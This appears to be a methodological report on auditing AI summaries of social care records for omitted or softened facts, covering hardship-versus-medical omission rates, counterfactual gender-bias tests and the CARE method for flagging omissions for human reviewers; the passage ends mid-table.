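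Models can add emotion as well as flatten it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models used more emotional language, both positive and negative, when they revised essays. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) studied 63 psychiatric notes that GPT-3.5 had rewritten for patients, and found that some exaggerated emotions and others narrowed the meaning. For example, "No suicidality" became a statement that the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts", which no longer covers intentions or behaviour. The prompt called for empathetic language, and the rewritten notes were 39% longer than the originals, so these errors may not resemble those in a short, neutral summary.

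### Why hardship might disappear more often

One possible cause is that a record may mention hardship only once, whereas critical medical facts often recur. In the repaired clinical notes that Fox and colleagues used to test judges, 51.6% of the critical entries appeared more than once. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for hardship in welfare records, or tested whether repeated facts in those records are less likely to be omitted.

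Some evidence points against this explanation. Lin and colleagues tested what predicts whether a clinician's own account of a hospital stay will reflect a sentence from the notes. The number of times the sentence recurred predicted this barely better than chance (AUROC 0.506), while a simple model based only on the sentence's words reached 0.767. If language models select facts as these clinicians did, a fact's subject and wording would matter much more than repetition. But these were human summaries, and the count covered repeats of the same sentence, which in hospital notes are often copied text. An independent second mention of a fact might have more effect.

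A fact's position in a long record might also affect whether it is omitted, particularly if the model neglects the middle. In the same test, position had an AUROC of 0.537, again for human summaries. AUROC would detect a steady preference for early or late sentences, but it could miss a dip in the middle, because high inclusion rates at the two ends would largely cancel out. Whether position affects what models omit from welfare records is untested.

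Templates are another plausible cause, since a tool that fills in headings for diagnosis, treatment and plan has no obvious place to record that a patient's son is violent. One of the Norwegian clinicians asked for a template that included the patient's psychological and social context. The template in Dubai marked subjects that nobody had discussed as "not done", which at least made those gaps visible. But a heading may not be enough. The Berlin software's template had a heading for social history, yet the software's accuracy in that section was only 0.70, compared with 0.84 for the humans. None of these studies compared the same records with and without a social heading.

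Instructions and training could both lead a model to write neutral or brief summaries that leave out distress. *Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction* (2025) describes summarising the same psychiatric discharge notes with a plain prompt, one about risk factors and one asking for a timeline. The researchers used the summaries to predict readmission, but a council could copy the design and count the hardship facts that appear in the summaries from each prompt.

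More work exists on training. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, rewarding text that people prefer while penalising the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. In simplified form, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ earlier model)

where KL measures how far the new model's word probabilities have moved from the earlier ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that summaries lose emotional words as this training proceeds. Where an earlier model might have called a situation "deeply concerning", the trained one may give a neutral statement. The paper connects this to the avoidance of controversial answers. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization* (2026) also reports a drift towards neutral tone, but identifies the KL penalty as a main cause.

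The second explanation is harder to accept on its own. The penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version, so if that version wrote "deeply concerning", the penalty should help preserve the phrase. Both papers also describe the facts as largely intact, so this mechanism would soften the wording more than it would omit facts. Researchers have tested it in general summarising, but not on case files.

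Some distress never reaches the summarising model. A transcript does not show a long silence before an answer, a shaking hand or a glance at a husband. People may also stay quiet about abuse or mental illness when they know that software is recording them, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) separates content that the model dropped from content that was never in the recording. A fact list made from the transcript can reveal only the first kind. To find signs that the transcript lost, the council could ask an experienced social worker to list audible signs of distress in a sample of recordings, or to attend some visits and note visible signs too.

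### Tagging the facts

To compare topics, the council first needs to label each of its 1,200 critical facts as either medical or hardship and distress. Medical facts include physical abilities, such as being unable to lift a pan. Hardship and distress covers isolation, money, housing, abuse, fear, grief, risk of self-harm and strain on carers. Four of Mrs Calder's six critical facts are medical: her arthritis, the two falls, the bath and the pan. The other two, living alone and lying on the floor for six hours, are hardship and distress.

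Two people should tag the facts independently, without knowing which ones the tool omitted. Otherwise they may be more likely to tag an omitted fact as hardship. They also need a rule for facts that fit both the hardship and medical labels, such as a woman skipping her insulin because she can't afford it. Since each item should contain only one fact, the council could split this into two, tagging the missed dose as medical and the reason for it as hardship.

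The taggers should also record how many separate places in the record state each fact and where it first appears. The page references in the fact lists already provide most of this.

The way facts are graded can bias the test before anyone counts omissions. If the rubric grades bruises as critical but fear as supporting, a comparison of critical facts will leave out much of the distress. "Misses her friends" is a supporting fact in Mrs Calder's list, although relationships are one of the outcomes in the care regulations. The council should run the comparison on supporting facts too, and publish the share of facts on each topic that it graded as critical.

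### Comparing the omission rates

Suppose the tags divide the 1,200 critical facts, 60 of which the tool omitted, as follows.

| | Medical facts omitted | Hardship or distress facts omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Stated once in the record | 14 of 200 (7.0%) | 37 of 400 (9.3%) |
| Stated more than once | 7 of 500 (1.4%) | 2 of 100 (2.0%) |
| All | 21 of 700 (3.0%) | 39 of 500 (7.8%) |

Overall, the tool omits facts about hardship and distress 2.6 times as often as medical facts. But 80% of the hardship and distress facts appear only once in the record, compared with 29% of the medical facts, and the tool omits facts stated once far more often than repeated facts, whatever their topic.

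To see how much of the gap this explains, the council can calculate how many hardship facts the tool would have omitted if it had treated them like medical facts with the same amount of repetition:

400 × 7.0% + 100 × 1.4% = 29.4

At the overall medical rate of 3%, it would have omitted 15 of the 500. It actually omitted 39, which is 24 more. Repetition accounts for about 14 of those 24 (29.4 − 15), or 60%. The other 10 or so remain unexplained.

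The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the two rows into one adjusted ratio. In each row, a is the number of hardship facts omitted out of h, b is the number of medical facts omitted out of m, and N is h + m. The ratio is

Σ(a × m / N) / Σ(b × h / N) = (12.33 + 1.67) / (9.33 + 1.17) = 1.33

Among facts repeated a similar number of times, the tool omits hardship about a third more often than other details, an adjusted ratio of 1.33. If the facts were independent, the 95% interval for this ratio would run from about 0.8 to 2.3. That includes 1, so the remaining difference could be chance. The unadjusted ratio of 2.6 has an interval of about 1.6 to 4.4, clearly above 1. The bootstrap described earlier, which redraws whole records, would give more reliable intervals. The council would need roughly 1,500 records to have an 80% chance of confirming an adjusted ratio of 1.33.

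### The adjustment does not remove the harm

The 39 facts are missing from the summaries whatever the cause, and an official who never learns that a man's son takes his pension will not act on it. The adjusted ratio helps to explain why facts are lost, but it does not show that the tool treats hardship fairly. The council should publish it alongside the unadjusted rates, which measure how often facts are left out, and use the unadjusted rates to decide whether the summaries are safe.

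The explanation still matters because the right repair depends on the cause. If repetition causes most of the gap, the council might tell the tool to look for facts that appear only once, or change an assessment form that gives family worries a single box. If a large gap remained after adjusting for repetition, the council would look first at the template and the instructions.

The test should also compare how often each kind of fact is softened. The raters marked another 48 critical facts as softened. If 12 of these were medical and 36 concerned hardship or distress, the tool lost or weakened 33 of 700 medical facts (4.7%) and 75 of 500 hardship facts (15%). The gap between the two rates is 10.3 percentage points, compared with 4.8 when only missing facts are counted, so a test that counted only missing facts would have overlooked more than half of it.

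The council will also want to separate abuse from debt and loneliness, but the numbers quickly become small. If 40 of the facts concern abuse and the tool omits 5 of them, the rate is 12.5%, with an interval from 5% to 26%. Comparing many topics also produces false alarms. With eight independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one apparent difference is 34% even if none exists. The council should choose one main comparison before the test and treat the others as leads to follow up. (Whether the tool also omits more for some groups of people is a separate question that needs counterfactual pairs.)

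### Adding position

The council can add position by dividing each record into thirds and noting where each fact first appears. A table with two topics, two levels of repetition and three positions has 12 cells, too many for 60 omissions. Logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of omission while holding the others constant, makes better use of the data:

log(odds of omission) = b₀ + b₁ × hardship + b₂ × stated once + b₃ × middle third + b₄ × last third

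Each feature is 1 if it applies to the fact and 0 if not. exp(b₁) is the odds of omission for a hardship fact divided by the odds for a medical fact with the same repetition and position. Without the two position terms, the council's data give a ratio of about 1.4. If adding them brought the ratio close to 1, position would explain much of the difference that repetition did not. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten omissions per feature, so 60 omissions are enough for these four features but not many more.

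### Changing one thing at a time

Regression can't prove that the tool omits facts because they are stated only once, since those facts may differ in other ways. Families may mention shameful things only once and in vague words, and the vagueness might cause the omission. The council can test causes directly by changing copies of the records or the tool's settings. It could take the 37 hardship facts that appeared once and were missing from the summaries, and run the tool again with one change each time.

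| Change | Facts that now appear, of 37 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| State the fact a second time, in different words | 20 |
| Move the fact to the first page | 9 |
| Add a heading for home life, money and worries | 24 |
| Delete "be neutral and concise" from the instructions | 11 |

Six facts return even when the council changes nothing, because the model's word choice is partly random, so the council has to subtract six from each of the other results. After subtraction, the second mention restores about 14 facts and the heading about 18. Moving the fact restores only 3, which could easily be chance. In this example, the new heading would be the most promising repair, because the council can add it without altering anyone's record.

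The council should test the heading on new records before adopting it, and recheck every critical fact, including the medical ones. If summaries have a fixed word limit, adding some facts can mean leaving out others, so a heading that restores 18 hardship facts might push out ten medical ones.

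## Testing whether facts are dropped for some people and kept for others

A tool that omits few facts overall may still omit more of them for women than for men, or for one ethnic group than for another. Comparing summaries of real women's and men's records won't settle the question, because the records differ in other ways. The women in the council's files may live alone more often or have longer assessments, and either could affect what the tool leaves out.

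Researchers test for this using counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one record that differ only in a personal attribute such as gender. If the tool summarises both versions many times and keeps fewer facts for the woman, the difference must come from either gender or chance.

### Counterfactual fairness

The computer scientist Matt Kusner and colleagues supplied the usual definition. A model treats a person fairly if its output would be the same had the person belonged to a different group and everything else stayed as it was. In symbols,

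P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a, X = x), for every output y and every other value a′

Here A is the attribute, a is the person's actual value of it, X is the rest of the record, and Ŷ(a′) is the model's output when the attribute is set to a′.

The definition suits outputs that are easy to compare, such as an insurance premium. Two summaries can differ in wording and still tell an official the same things, so the council needs a version based on its fact lists. For each fact f on the list,

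P(summary conveys f | the record describes a woman) = P(summary conveys f | the same record describes a man)

Both sides are probabilities because a model's choice of words is partly random. A single pair of summaries is therefore weak evidence about fairness, whether the two match or differ.

### The London care records

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applied the counterfactual test to real social care records. The texts were social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, written for one London council between 2010 and 2020. Meta's Llama 3 corrected each text's spelling and punctuation, then wrote a version with the gender changed. Rickman kept only pairs whose two versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, apart from gendered words. This left 617 records, 361 originally about women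 and 256 about men.

Four models summarised both versions of every record at six maximum lengths. Two of the models, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, dated from 2024. The other two, BART and T5, dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks. The total was 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (The university's press release, LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.)

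Rickman counted how often words from four lists appeared in the summaries. These words appeared equally often for each gender in the original texts, so any difference came from the summarising.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
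| Subjective judgements, such as "rude" | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used physical health words 4.7% more often for men than for women, and mental health words 8.1% more often. Both differences were statistically significant, as was the difference in physical appearance words. Llama 3 showed no significant difference for any word list or any single word.

The average effect was small. Gemma generated 3,702 summaries for each gender, so the gap in physical health words amounts to one extra word for men in every five or six summaries. But some pairs differed a lot.

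| Gemma's summary of the man | Gemma's summary of the woman |
|---|---|
| "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care" |
| Treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | Had "subsequent health complications" |

In the first pair, the woman's summary omits her poor mobility and lack of a care package, so an official could reasonably conclude that she needs no help. The second pair is an example of softening, because the illnesses appear only as "complications".

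Two programs that score emotional tone rated Gemma's summaries of men as more negative. This doesn't mean that the men were worse off, because a summary that lists more illnesses sounds gloomier but also makes a stronger case for support.

### Omitted or invented

If the man's summary mentions delirium and the woman's does not, the model may have omitted it for her or invented it for him. To find out which was more likely, Rickman searched the records and summaries for 54 medical terms. Across 29,616 summaries, that made 1,599,264 comparisons. In 18 of them, the summary contained a term that the record lacked, 11 times for women and 7 for men.

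The 1.6 million figure makes invention look even rarer than it was, because most summaries had no reason to mention most of the terms. A more useful comparison is between the 18 invented terms from all four models and the 674 extra physical health words that Gemma alone used for men. Invention is far too rare to explain the gap, so Rickman concludes that it arose mainly because texts about women omitted specific problems.

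The counts don't quite support that conclusion. They show that health words were missing, but a summary can lose a word and keep the fact. For example, Gemma called one person "disabled" when the record described a man and a "wheelchair user" when it described a woman, and the second term is more informative. Gemma also used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, but some of the women's summaries said "requires assistance" instead, which a careful official might read in the same way. Without a fact list, nobody can tell how much of the gap is omission, how much is softening and how much is harmless rewording.

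The way the summaries began may also explain part of the gap. Gemma often opened a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes", and it used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. In a summary limited to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), this leaves less room to mention her illnesses.

### How far the result reaches

Gemma and Llama 3 were small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and could run on an ordinary graphics card. Google responded that Gemma had since reached its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*. LSE says it is unclear which models English councils use. The result therefore shows that a model can treat men and women differently when summarising care records, but not that any council's current tool does so.

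The texts were also much shorter than real case files. Rickman excluded those under 200 words, and those over 500 because they overloaded the graphics card. Rickman also excluded texts that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the gender would have changed the situation. The study therefore provides no evidence about some of the cases in which an omission could be most dangerous.

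Rickman argues that officials who read the summaries might judge a woman's needs to be less urgent. This is plausible, but the study did not test it, since nobody made a decision from the summaries.

Rickman also did not summarise the same version repeatedly with the same settings, which would have shown how much the word counts vary by chance. The six lengths provide some reassurance because they act as partial repeats, and so does a test on about 400 invented case notes, which produced the same pattern. Gemma used more health words for men, and Llama 3 showed no significant difference. Rickman's public repository, *samrickman/evaluate-llm-gender-bias-ltc* (2024), holds the code and the invented notes, so a council could run the test on a current model.

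### Separating bias from random variation

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five newer models to rate how urgently emergency patients needed care, using 9,346 pairs of short case descriptions that differed only in gender and first name. The two ratings differed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of these ratings would have differed even if the descriptions had been identical, which is why tests need to run each description more than once.

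To estimate how many rating changes were random, the researchers gave one model, Gemini 3 Flash, the same 500 descriptions twice. Its rating changed for 0.4% of them, compared with 11.7% when the researchers changed the gender and name, so most of those changes were not random.

For another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the number of rating changes is almost useless as a measure of bias. The researchers also ran every pair with the name, age and gender removed, which should leave two nearly identical texts. DeepSeek's rating still changed in 11.9% of pairs, compared with 12.0% with gender included. But the direction of the changes differed. With gender included, DeepSeek rated the woman's case as less urgent than the man's 2.15 times as often as the reverse, while the changes split evenly once gender was removed.

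A model can also change its answers often without favouring anyone much. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate of changes, 43.8%, but they were split almost evenly (0.92 to 1). A council that looked only at how often paired summaries differ might therefore reject an erratic tool as biased and accept one that changes its answers less often but consistently disadvantages women.

### Newer models and other groups

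No published study appears to have repeated Rickman's test on care records with a model from 2025 or 2026. Young and Matthews used newer models, but they tested urgency ratings, not summaries. There is also little evidence about attributes other than gender.

On **ethnicity**, the closest experiment concerns job applications. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave résumés names typical of Black or white men or women and had six models summarise each version five times. They tested whether the paired summaries differed in qualities such as tone and reading time. Changing the gender made almost no difference, but changing the race produced significant differences in about 17% of the tests for the worst model, Mixtral 8x7B. None of the measures counted facts. The researchers also added clubs and volunteering that reflected each applicant's background,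 so some summaries may have differed because the résumés did.

*Whose Story Gets Told?* compared three small models' summaries of 154 life-story interviews with Black and white Americans. The summaries reused the speakers' own words about equally for every group. But on a measure of similarity in meaning, each model's summaries matched the interviews more closely for white men than for at least one other group. Each person told a different story, so this was not a counterfactual test. The psychologists who reviewed the summaries answered questions about omissions, but the researchers discarded those answers because the psychologists had misunderstood which part of the interview the summaries covered.

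The same study included an experiment closer to a counterfactual pair, in which the researchers left the interview unchanged and added one sentence to the prompt stating the speaker's race and gender. All three models were then less likely to name self-awareness or personal growth among the values of Black men. A council could use this design wherever its software passes a person's recorded ethnicity to the model along with the notes.

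Much of the loss related to **language and accent** may occur before summarising. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites a study in which speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) cites later work arguing that such errors disproportionately affect people with speech disorders, psychiatric conditions or non-native accents. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits with English and Spanish speakers in which scribes copied interpreters' mistakes into the notes. Tests that swap words in a finished transcript cannot detect any of these losses.

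*Ambient scribe in general practice* found no differences by patients' age, background or education, but the scribe's summaries were worse when patients switched between languages. Such patients seldom appear in tests, since most published evaluations of scribes have mainly covered English speakers in straightforward visits, according to *Beyond Time Saved*.

There seem to be no counterfactual tests of summaries for class, disability or immigration status. The nearest evidence is about decisions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit of emergency triage in which models reordered patients harmfully in response to homelessness, age, substance use and psychiatric history, but not race, language or insurance.

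*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports that adding summaries of case notes to a model's data tended to narrow the difference in its accuracy for men and women. The result concerns predictions from data with far more men than women, so it may not apply to care assessments, but it is a reason to test a tool for bias rather than assume it.

### Making the pairs

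Swapping gender takes more care than replacing "she" with "he". *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes the problems with a program that swaps words from a fixed list. "Her" can become "him" or "his", names stay the same, and the program changes the gender of everyone in the text. In Mrs Calder's record, it would turn the daughter who visits on Sundays into a son, so the two versions would differ in the carer's gender as well as Mrs Calder's. The correct counterfactual is a Mr Calder, a widower since 2019, whose daughter still visits on Sundays.

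A test for gender bias needs to change first names as well as titles and pronouns, or it could miss a bias that appears in actual use. In a follow-up test by Young and Matthews, Gemini's bias against women disappeared when the stated gender changed but the name did not, while much of DeepSeek's remained.

The council should include records that were originally about men as well as ones about women. If the tool omits more from the edited version whichever way the gender was swapped, the cause is probably the editing and not the gender.

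The person or model scoring the summaries could also be biased. Rickman first ran three tone-scoring programs on the paired records themselves, and dropped one because it gave different scores to texts that were identical except for gender. The council can test a model judge the same way. It can also replace names, titles and pronouns with neutral ones before human raters see the summaries.

### Repeating the test with a fact list

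Suppose the council can cleanly swap the gender in 160 of its 200 records. It summarises the original and swapped versions four times each, which gives 1,280 summaries, and raters check each summary for the record's six critical facts. At two minutes a summary, one rater would need about 43 hours.

| | Checks of critical facts | Facts omitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record describes a woman | 3,840 | 250 | 6.5% |
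| Record describes a man | 3,840 | 192 | 5.0% |

Because facts from the same record are not independent, the council should calculate one number per record: the omission rate in the woman's four summaries minus the rate in the man's. The average of these differences is 1.5 percentage points. If their standard deviation, s, is 6 points, the paired t-test gives

t = average difference / (s / √n) = 1.51 / (6 / √160) ≈ 3.2

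If the tool treated both versions alike, a value this far from zero would occur in about one test in 500. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 to 2.4 points, so the tool very probably omits more critical facts for women.

The repeats also show how much of the variation is random. Suppose that 6.0% of the critical facts appear in only one of two summaries of the same version, and that the figure is 6.7% when one summary is of the woman and the other is of the man. Most of the differences in a single pair of summaries would then be random.

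With only one summary of each version, the council might have found 39 facts missing only from the woman's summary and 25 missing only from the man's. Even if the facts were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in about one test in ten, so the council could easily have missed the bias.

The test should make the same comparison for softened facts, since Gemma's summaries about women often kept a fact but put it in vaguer words. It should also measure each group's omission rate, not just the gap between groups, because a tool that omitted 20% of critical facts for everyone would show no gap and still be unsafe.

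If the council finds a bias, asking the model to ignore gender may not remove it. When Young and Matthews told the models not to let demographics influence them, DeepSeek's ratio fell only from 2.15 to 2.12, although Gemini's fell from 1.34 to 1.10. Hiding the name, age and gender narrowed both models' gender gaps more, but it also made their ratings less accurate, especially DeepSeek's. The council could hide only the name and gender before the model summarises the record, restore them in the summary, and then repeat the test.

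### Attributes that cannot be swapped cleanly

A counterfactual pair is useful only if both versions should lead to the same decision. For some attributes this is rarely true.

| Attribute | What the council can change | When the change alters the case |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Title, pronouns and first name | The record mentions domestic violence, pregnancy, a mastectomy or prostate disease |
| Ethnicity | Recorded ethnicity and name | The person has suffered racism or needs an interpreter |
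| Class | A former job, such as piano teacher to cleaner | The change affects income, debts or housing |
| Dialect | The wording of quotations | The new wording has a different meaning, which a speaker of the dialect should check |
| Age | A year or two | A larger change makes falls or memory loss mean something different |
| Disability | Very little | The disability is usually the reason for the person's needs |
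| Immigration status | Very little | The status can decide what support the law allows |

Where a swap isn't possible, the council can compare real groups, such as people assessed with and without an interpreter. It can add the group and the length of the record to the regression it used to compare hardship with medical facts. This gives weaker evidence than a swap, because the groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded. The council can just measure how often the tool omits domestic violence, using extra records chosen for the purpose.

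Testing whether accents affect which facts are dropped has to start with audio. The council could record several people with different accents reading the same script of a home visit, then check the tool's summary of each recording against one fact list. Only the voice changes between recordings, so any two of them also form a counterfactual pair. Checking the transcripts against the same list would show whether a missing fact was lost when the software converted speech to text or when the model wrote the summary.

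## Helping a human reviewer find omissions

The council's tests measure what the tool leaves out, but in daily use most organisations rely on a person to catch omissions before anyone acts on the summary. The social worker who made the visit might correct the draft, or the official making the decision might look through the full record. This protection depends on how many omissions people notice, which experiments can measure.

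### How many omissions people catch

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review the messages. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and a similar share of the objective errors. If the council's reviewers caught the same share of the 60 critical facts missing from its 200 summaries, they would miss about 40 to 45 of them.

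Model judges, by contrast, are much better at noticing false statements than omissions. The physicians may have read the drafts to see whether they made sense and rarely checked them against the source, which would make both kinds of error hard to see. Messages to patients also differ from case summaries, so the council's reviewers could do better or worse than the physicians did.

Reviewers find more omissions when the task is easier. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 12 radiologists looked for words missing from reports, where the remaining text made the gaps evident. They caught 61.8% on average, but individuals ranged from 42% to 92%. In another study, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors or ignored ones they considered trivial.

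A draft can also influence what its reviewer considers important. Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* describes a simulation in which doctors answered patients with and without a model's draft. The replies they wrote without a draft differed significantly in content from both the drafts and the replies they wrote with a draft's help. The researchers saw this as early evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point. The model's errors mostly concerned the overall clinical picture and how urgent the situation was, so a doctor who anchors on such a draft might underestimate the urgency too.

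### How social workers check

The Ada Lovelace Institute published a study of AI transcription tools in social work in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to the advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). They then grouped the answers by theme.

*Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article by the institute's associate director, reports that some social workers spent a few minutes checking the tools' output and others spent hours. Some used only the transcripts, while others also used the summaries. The social workers took full responsibility for the result, but it was unclear how much checking was enough.

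The social workers described serious errors they had caught, including "gibberish" around names and false reports of suicidal ideation. Both are added or altered content. Omissions were not necessarily rarer, because people can describe only the errors they noticed. A social worker who approved a summary without noticing that it left out the night carer's line about a bruise could not have reported that omission to a researcher.

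For the same reason, the interviews cannot show how often errors occur. That would require knowing how many summaries the social workers had read and how many errors they had missed. Parker calls the sample small and accepts that the tools, used responsibly, may produce records at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes.

Parker also argues that councils should reserve some of the time saved for checking. This may conflict with how councils judge the tools. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, the institute found that local authorities' evaluations focus on efficiency rather than the effect on people who receive care. Because checking takes time, a council that measures only time saved will rate the tools highest where staff check least.

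Unlike the official, the social worker who made the visit may remember something the summary omits. The council should have them check the draft soon after the visit, before their memory fades.

### Flagging sentences in the record

Software can help by pointing the reviewer to the parts of the record most likely to contain something the summary left out. OmitEHR does this for hospital notes. CARE (Conformal Assessment for Risk Evaluation), the method developed by Bedi and colleagues, also aims to limit the share of omissions it leaves unflagged. It works in four steps.

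1. A strong model, GPT-5, labels every sentence in a set of example records. It decides whether a good summary should include the sentence, using a human-written summary as a guide, and whether the summary being checked conveys it. An important sentence that the summary does not convey is a true omission.
2. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, scores the same sentences without seeing the human-written summary. It rates importance as essential (1), relevant (0.5) or not relevant (0), and coverage as covered (1), partly covered (0.5) or omitted (0). It does this five times, and the software averages the scores.
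3. The software compares these scores with the labels to choose two thresholds, τ for importance and γ for non-coverage, which is 1 minus the coverage score.
4. When a new summary arrives, the cheaper model scores every sentence in its record. The software flags each sentence that reaches both thresholds, and the reviewer reads the flagged sentences.

Suppose a summary of Mrs Calder's record mentions her two falls but not the cat or the six hours on the floor. The scores in the table are invented, but the thresholds, τ = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, are those Bedi and colleagues obtained for hospital discharge notes.

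| Sentence in the record | Importance | Non-coverage | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She fell twice in March." | 1.0 | 0.0 | No |
| "After the second fall she lay on the kitchen floor for six hours until a neighbour heard her." | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes |
| "She has a cat and used to teach the piano." | 0.1 | 1.0 | No |

These thresholds are cautious. If even one of the five ratings is "partly covered", non-coverage rises to 0.1, so an important sentence goes unflagged only when all five ratings are that the summary fully covers it.

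The software has to choose both thresholds together. If it set the importance threshold first and then added an untested coverage threshold, the second could remove sentences that the first had correctly kept. When Bedi and colleagues tried this, the flags missed between 18.8% and 49.8% of a document's omissions on average, depending on the kind of text, against a target of 15%.

CARE therefore tests pairs of thresholds on the labelled documents. It starts with the lowest pair, which flags everything, and works towards stricter ones until a pair fails a statistical test. It then uses the passing pair that flags the fewest sentences. If none passes, it flags the whole record.

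### What the guarantee covers

For each document, the researchers calculate a loss:

L = true omissions left unflagged / all true omissions in the document

The loss is 0 if the document has no omissions. R(τ, γ) is the average loss over all documents of the same kind, including future ones. With a 15% target and 95% confidence, the guarantee is

P(R(τ, γ) ≤ 0.15) ≥ 0.95

If the council repeated the calibration with many different random sets of documents, at least 95% of the calibrations would produce thresholds that leave an average of no more than 15% of a document's omissions unflagged.

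The council needs at least 19 labelled documents for this, by the same arithmetic as in a test that finds no failures. If the thresholds missed every omission in 15% of documents and none in the rest, a random sample of 18 documents would have a 5.4% chance (0.85¹⁸) of containing none of the documents with missed omissions. With 19 documents, the chance would be 4.6%. If the target were 5% of documents instead of 15%, the council would need at least 59.

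Calibrating CARE on more documents reduces how much the reviewer has to read. For hospital discharge notes, CARE flagged an average of 99 sentences per document when the researchers calibrated it on 25 documents, but 79 when they used 100.

Documents without omissions count as a loss of 0, which makes the target easier to meet. Only 24% of the council's summaries omitted a critical fact. If the council calibrated CARE on all its summaries, the flags could miss an average of 62% of the critical facts omitted from those summaries and still meet the target, since 0.24 × 62% is just under 15%. The council should calibrate only on the summaries that omitted a critical fact, which its raters have already identified.

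An average can also hide poor results for a small group. On the council's figures, records of suspected abuse or neglect account for about 8% of the summaries that lack a critical fact. Suppose the flags missed every omission in those summaries and 7% of the omissions in the rest:

0.08 × 100% + 0.92 × 7% = 14.4%

CARE could meet its target without helping in the most dangerous cases. Bedi and colleagues state that CARE's guarantee does not apply to individual documents or subgroups. In their results for conversations between doctors and patients, the average loss was 5.7%, but in at least one conversation in 20 the flags missed half or more of the omissions.

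The council could calibrate separately on records of suspected abuse or neglect. Of the 50 such records it checked, 20 had summaries that were missing a critical fact, which is barely above the minimum. With so few, the test would fail if every omission in just one summary went unflagged, so the council would need to label more of these records.

The guarantee also depends on the labels. GPT-5 judged importance with the help of a human-written summary, so its labels can repeat the writer's omissions. The council can replace them with its own graded facts. People's labels also differ. When the researchers rescored 15 conversations against two clinicians' labels, the average loss was 6.7% using one clinician's labels and 21.0% using the other's.

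### How much is left to read

CARE flagged about 90% of the omissions in every kind of text, but the reading it required varied greatly.

| Text | Share of source sentences flagged | Share of omissions flagged | Documents with at least one omission unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 26.4% | 90.4% | 2.6% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 29.3% | 88.7% | 11.9% |
| Hospital discharge notes | 62.0% | 89.5% | 63.0% |
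| All the notes from a hospital stay | 65.7% | 90.9% | 93.6% |
| Biomedical research articles | 72.2% | 92.1% | 55.9% |

CARE flagged 62% of the sentences in the discharge notes. A reviewer who read only those would come across 89.5% of the omissions, compared with about 62% if they read the same number of sentences at random. They would still have to read most of the source, and CARE would miss at least one omission in most of the long documents.

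Case files may be much longer than any of these texts. In the researchers' trial, clinicians reviewing without flags took 8.4 seconds per source sentence. At that speed, a 300-page file with 30 sentences to a page would take 21 hours. If CARE flagged two-thirds of the sentences, the review would still take about 14 hours.

Merging repeated text would help, since about 19% of the flagged sentences in the notes from whole hospital stays repeated something CARE had already flagged. The council could also reduce the number of flags by accepting a higher target for routine cases, while keeping a strict one for cases involving possible danger. The software is cheap by comparison, with estimated model fees of 3 US cents for a conversation and 87 cents for the notes from a hospital stay.

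### Whether the flags help reviewers

Bedi and colleagues tested the flags in 75 reviews. Three clinicians each received 25 doctor–patient conversations or discharge notes, along with a model's summary of each one. They highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, then edited the summary. The researchers randomly assigned each document to be reviewed with or without flags.

| Share of true omissions | Without flags | With flags |
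|---|---|---|
| The clinician highlighted it or CARE flagged it | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| The clinician highlighted it | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| CARE flagged it | – | 56.7% |
| Only the clinician highlighted it | 50.4% | 22.3% |

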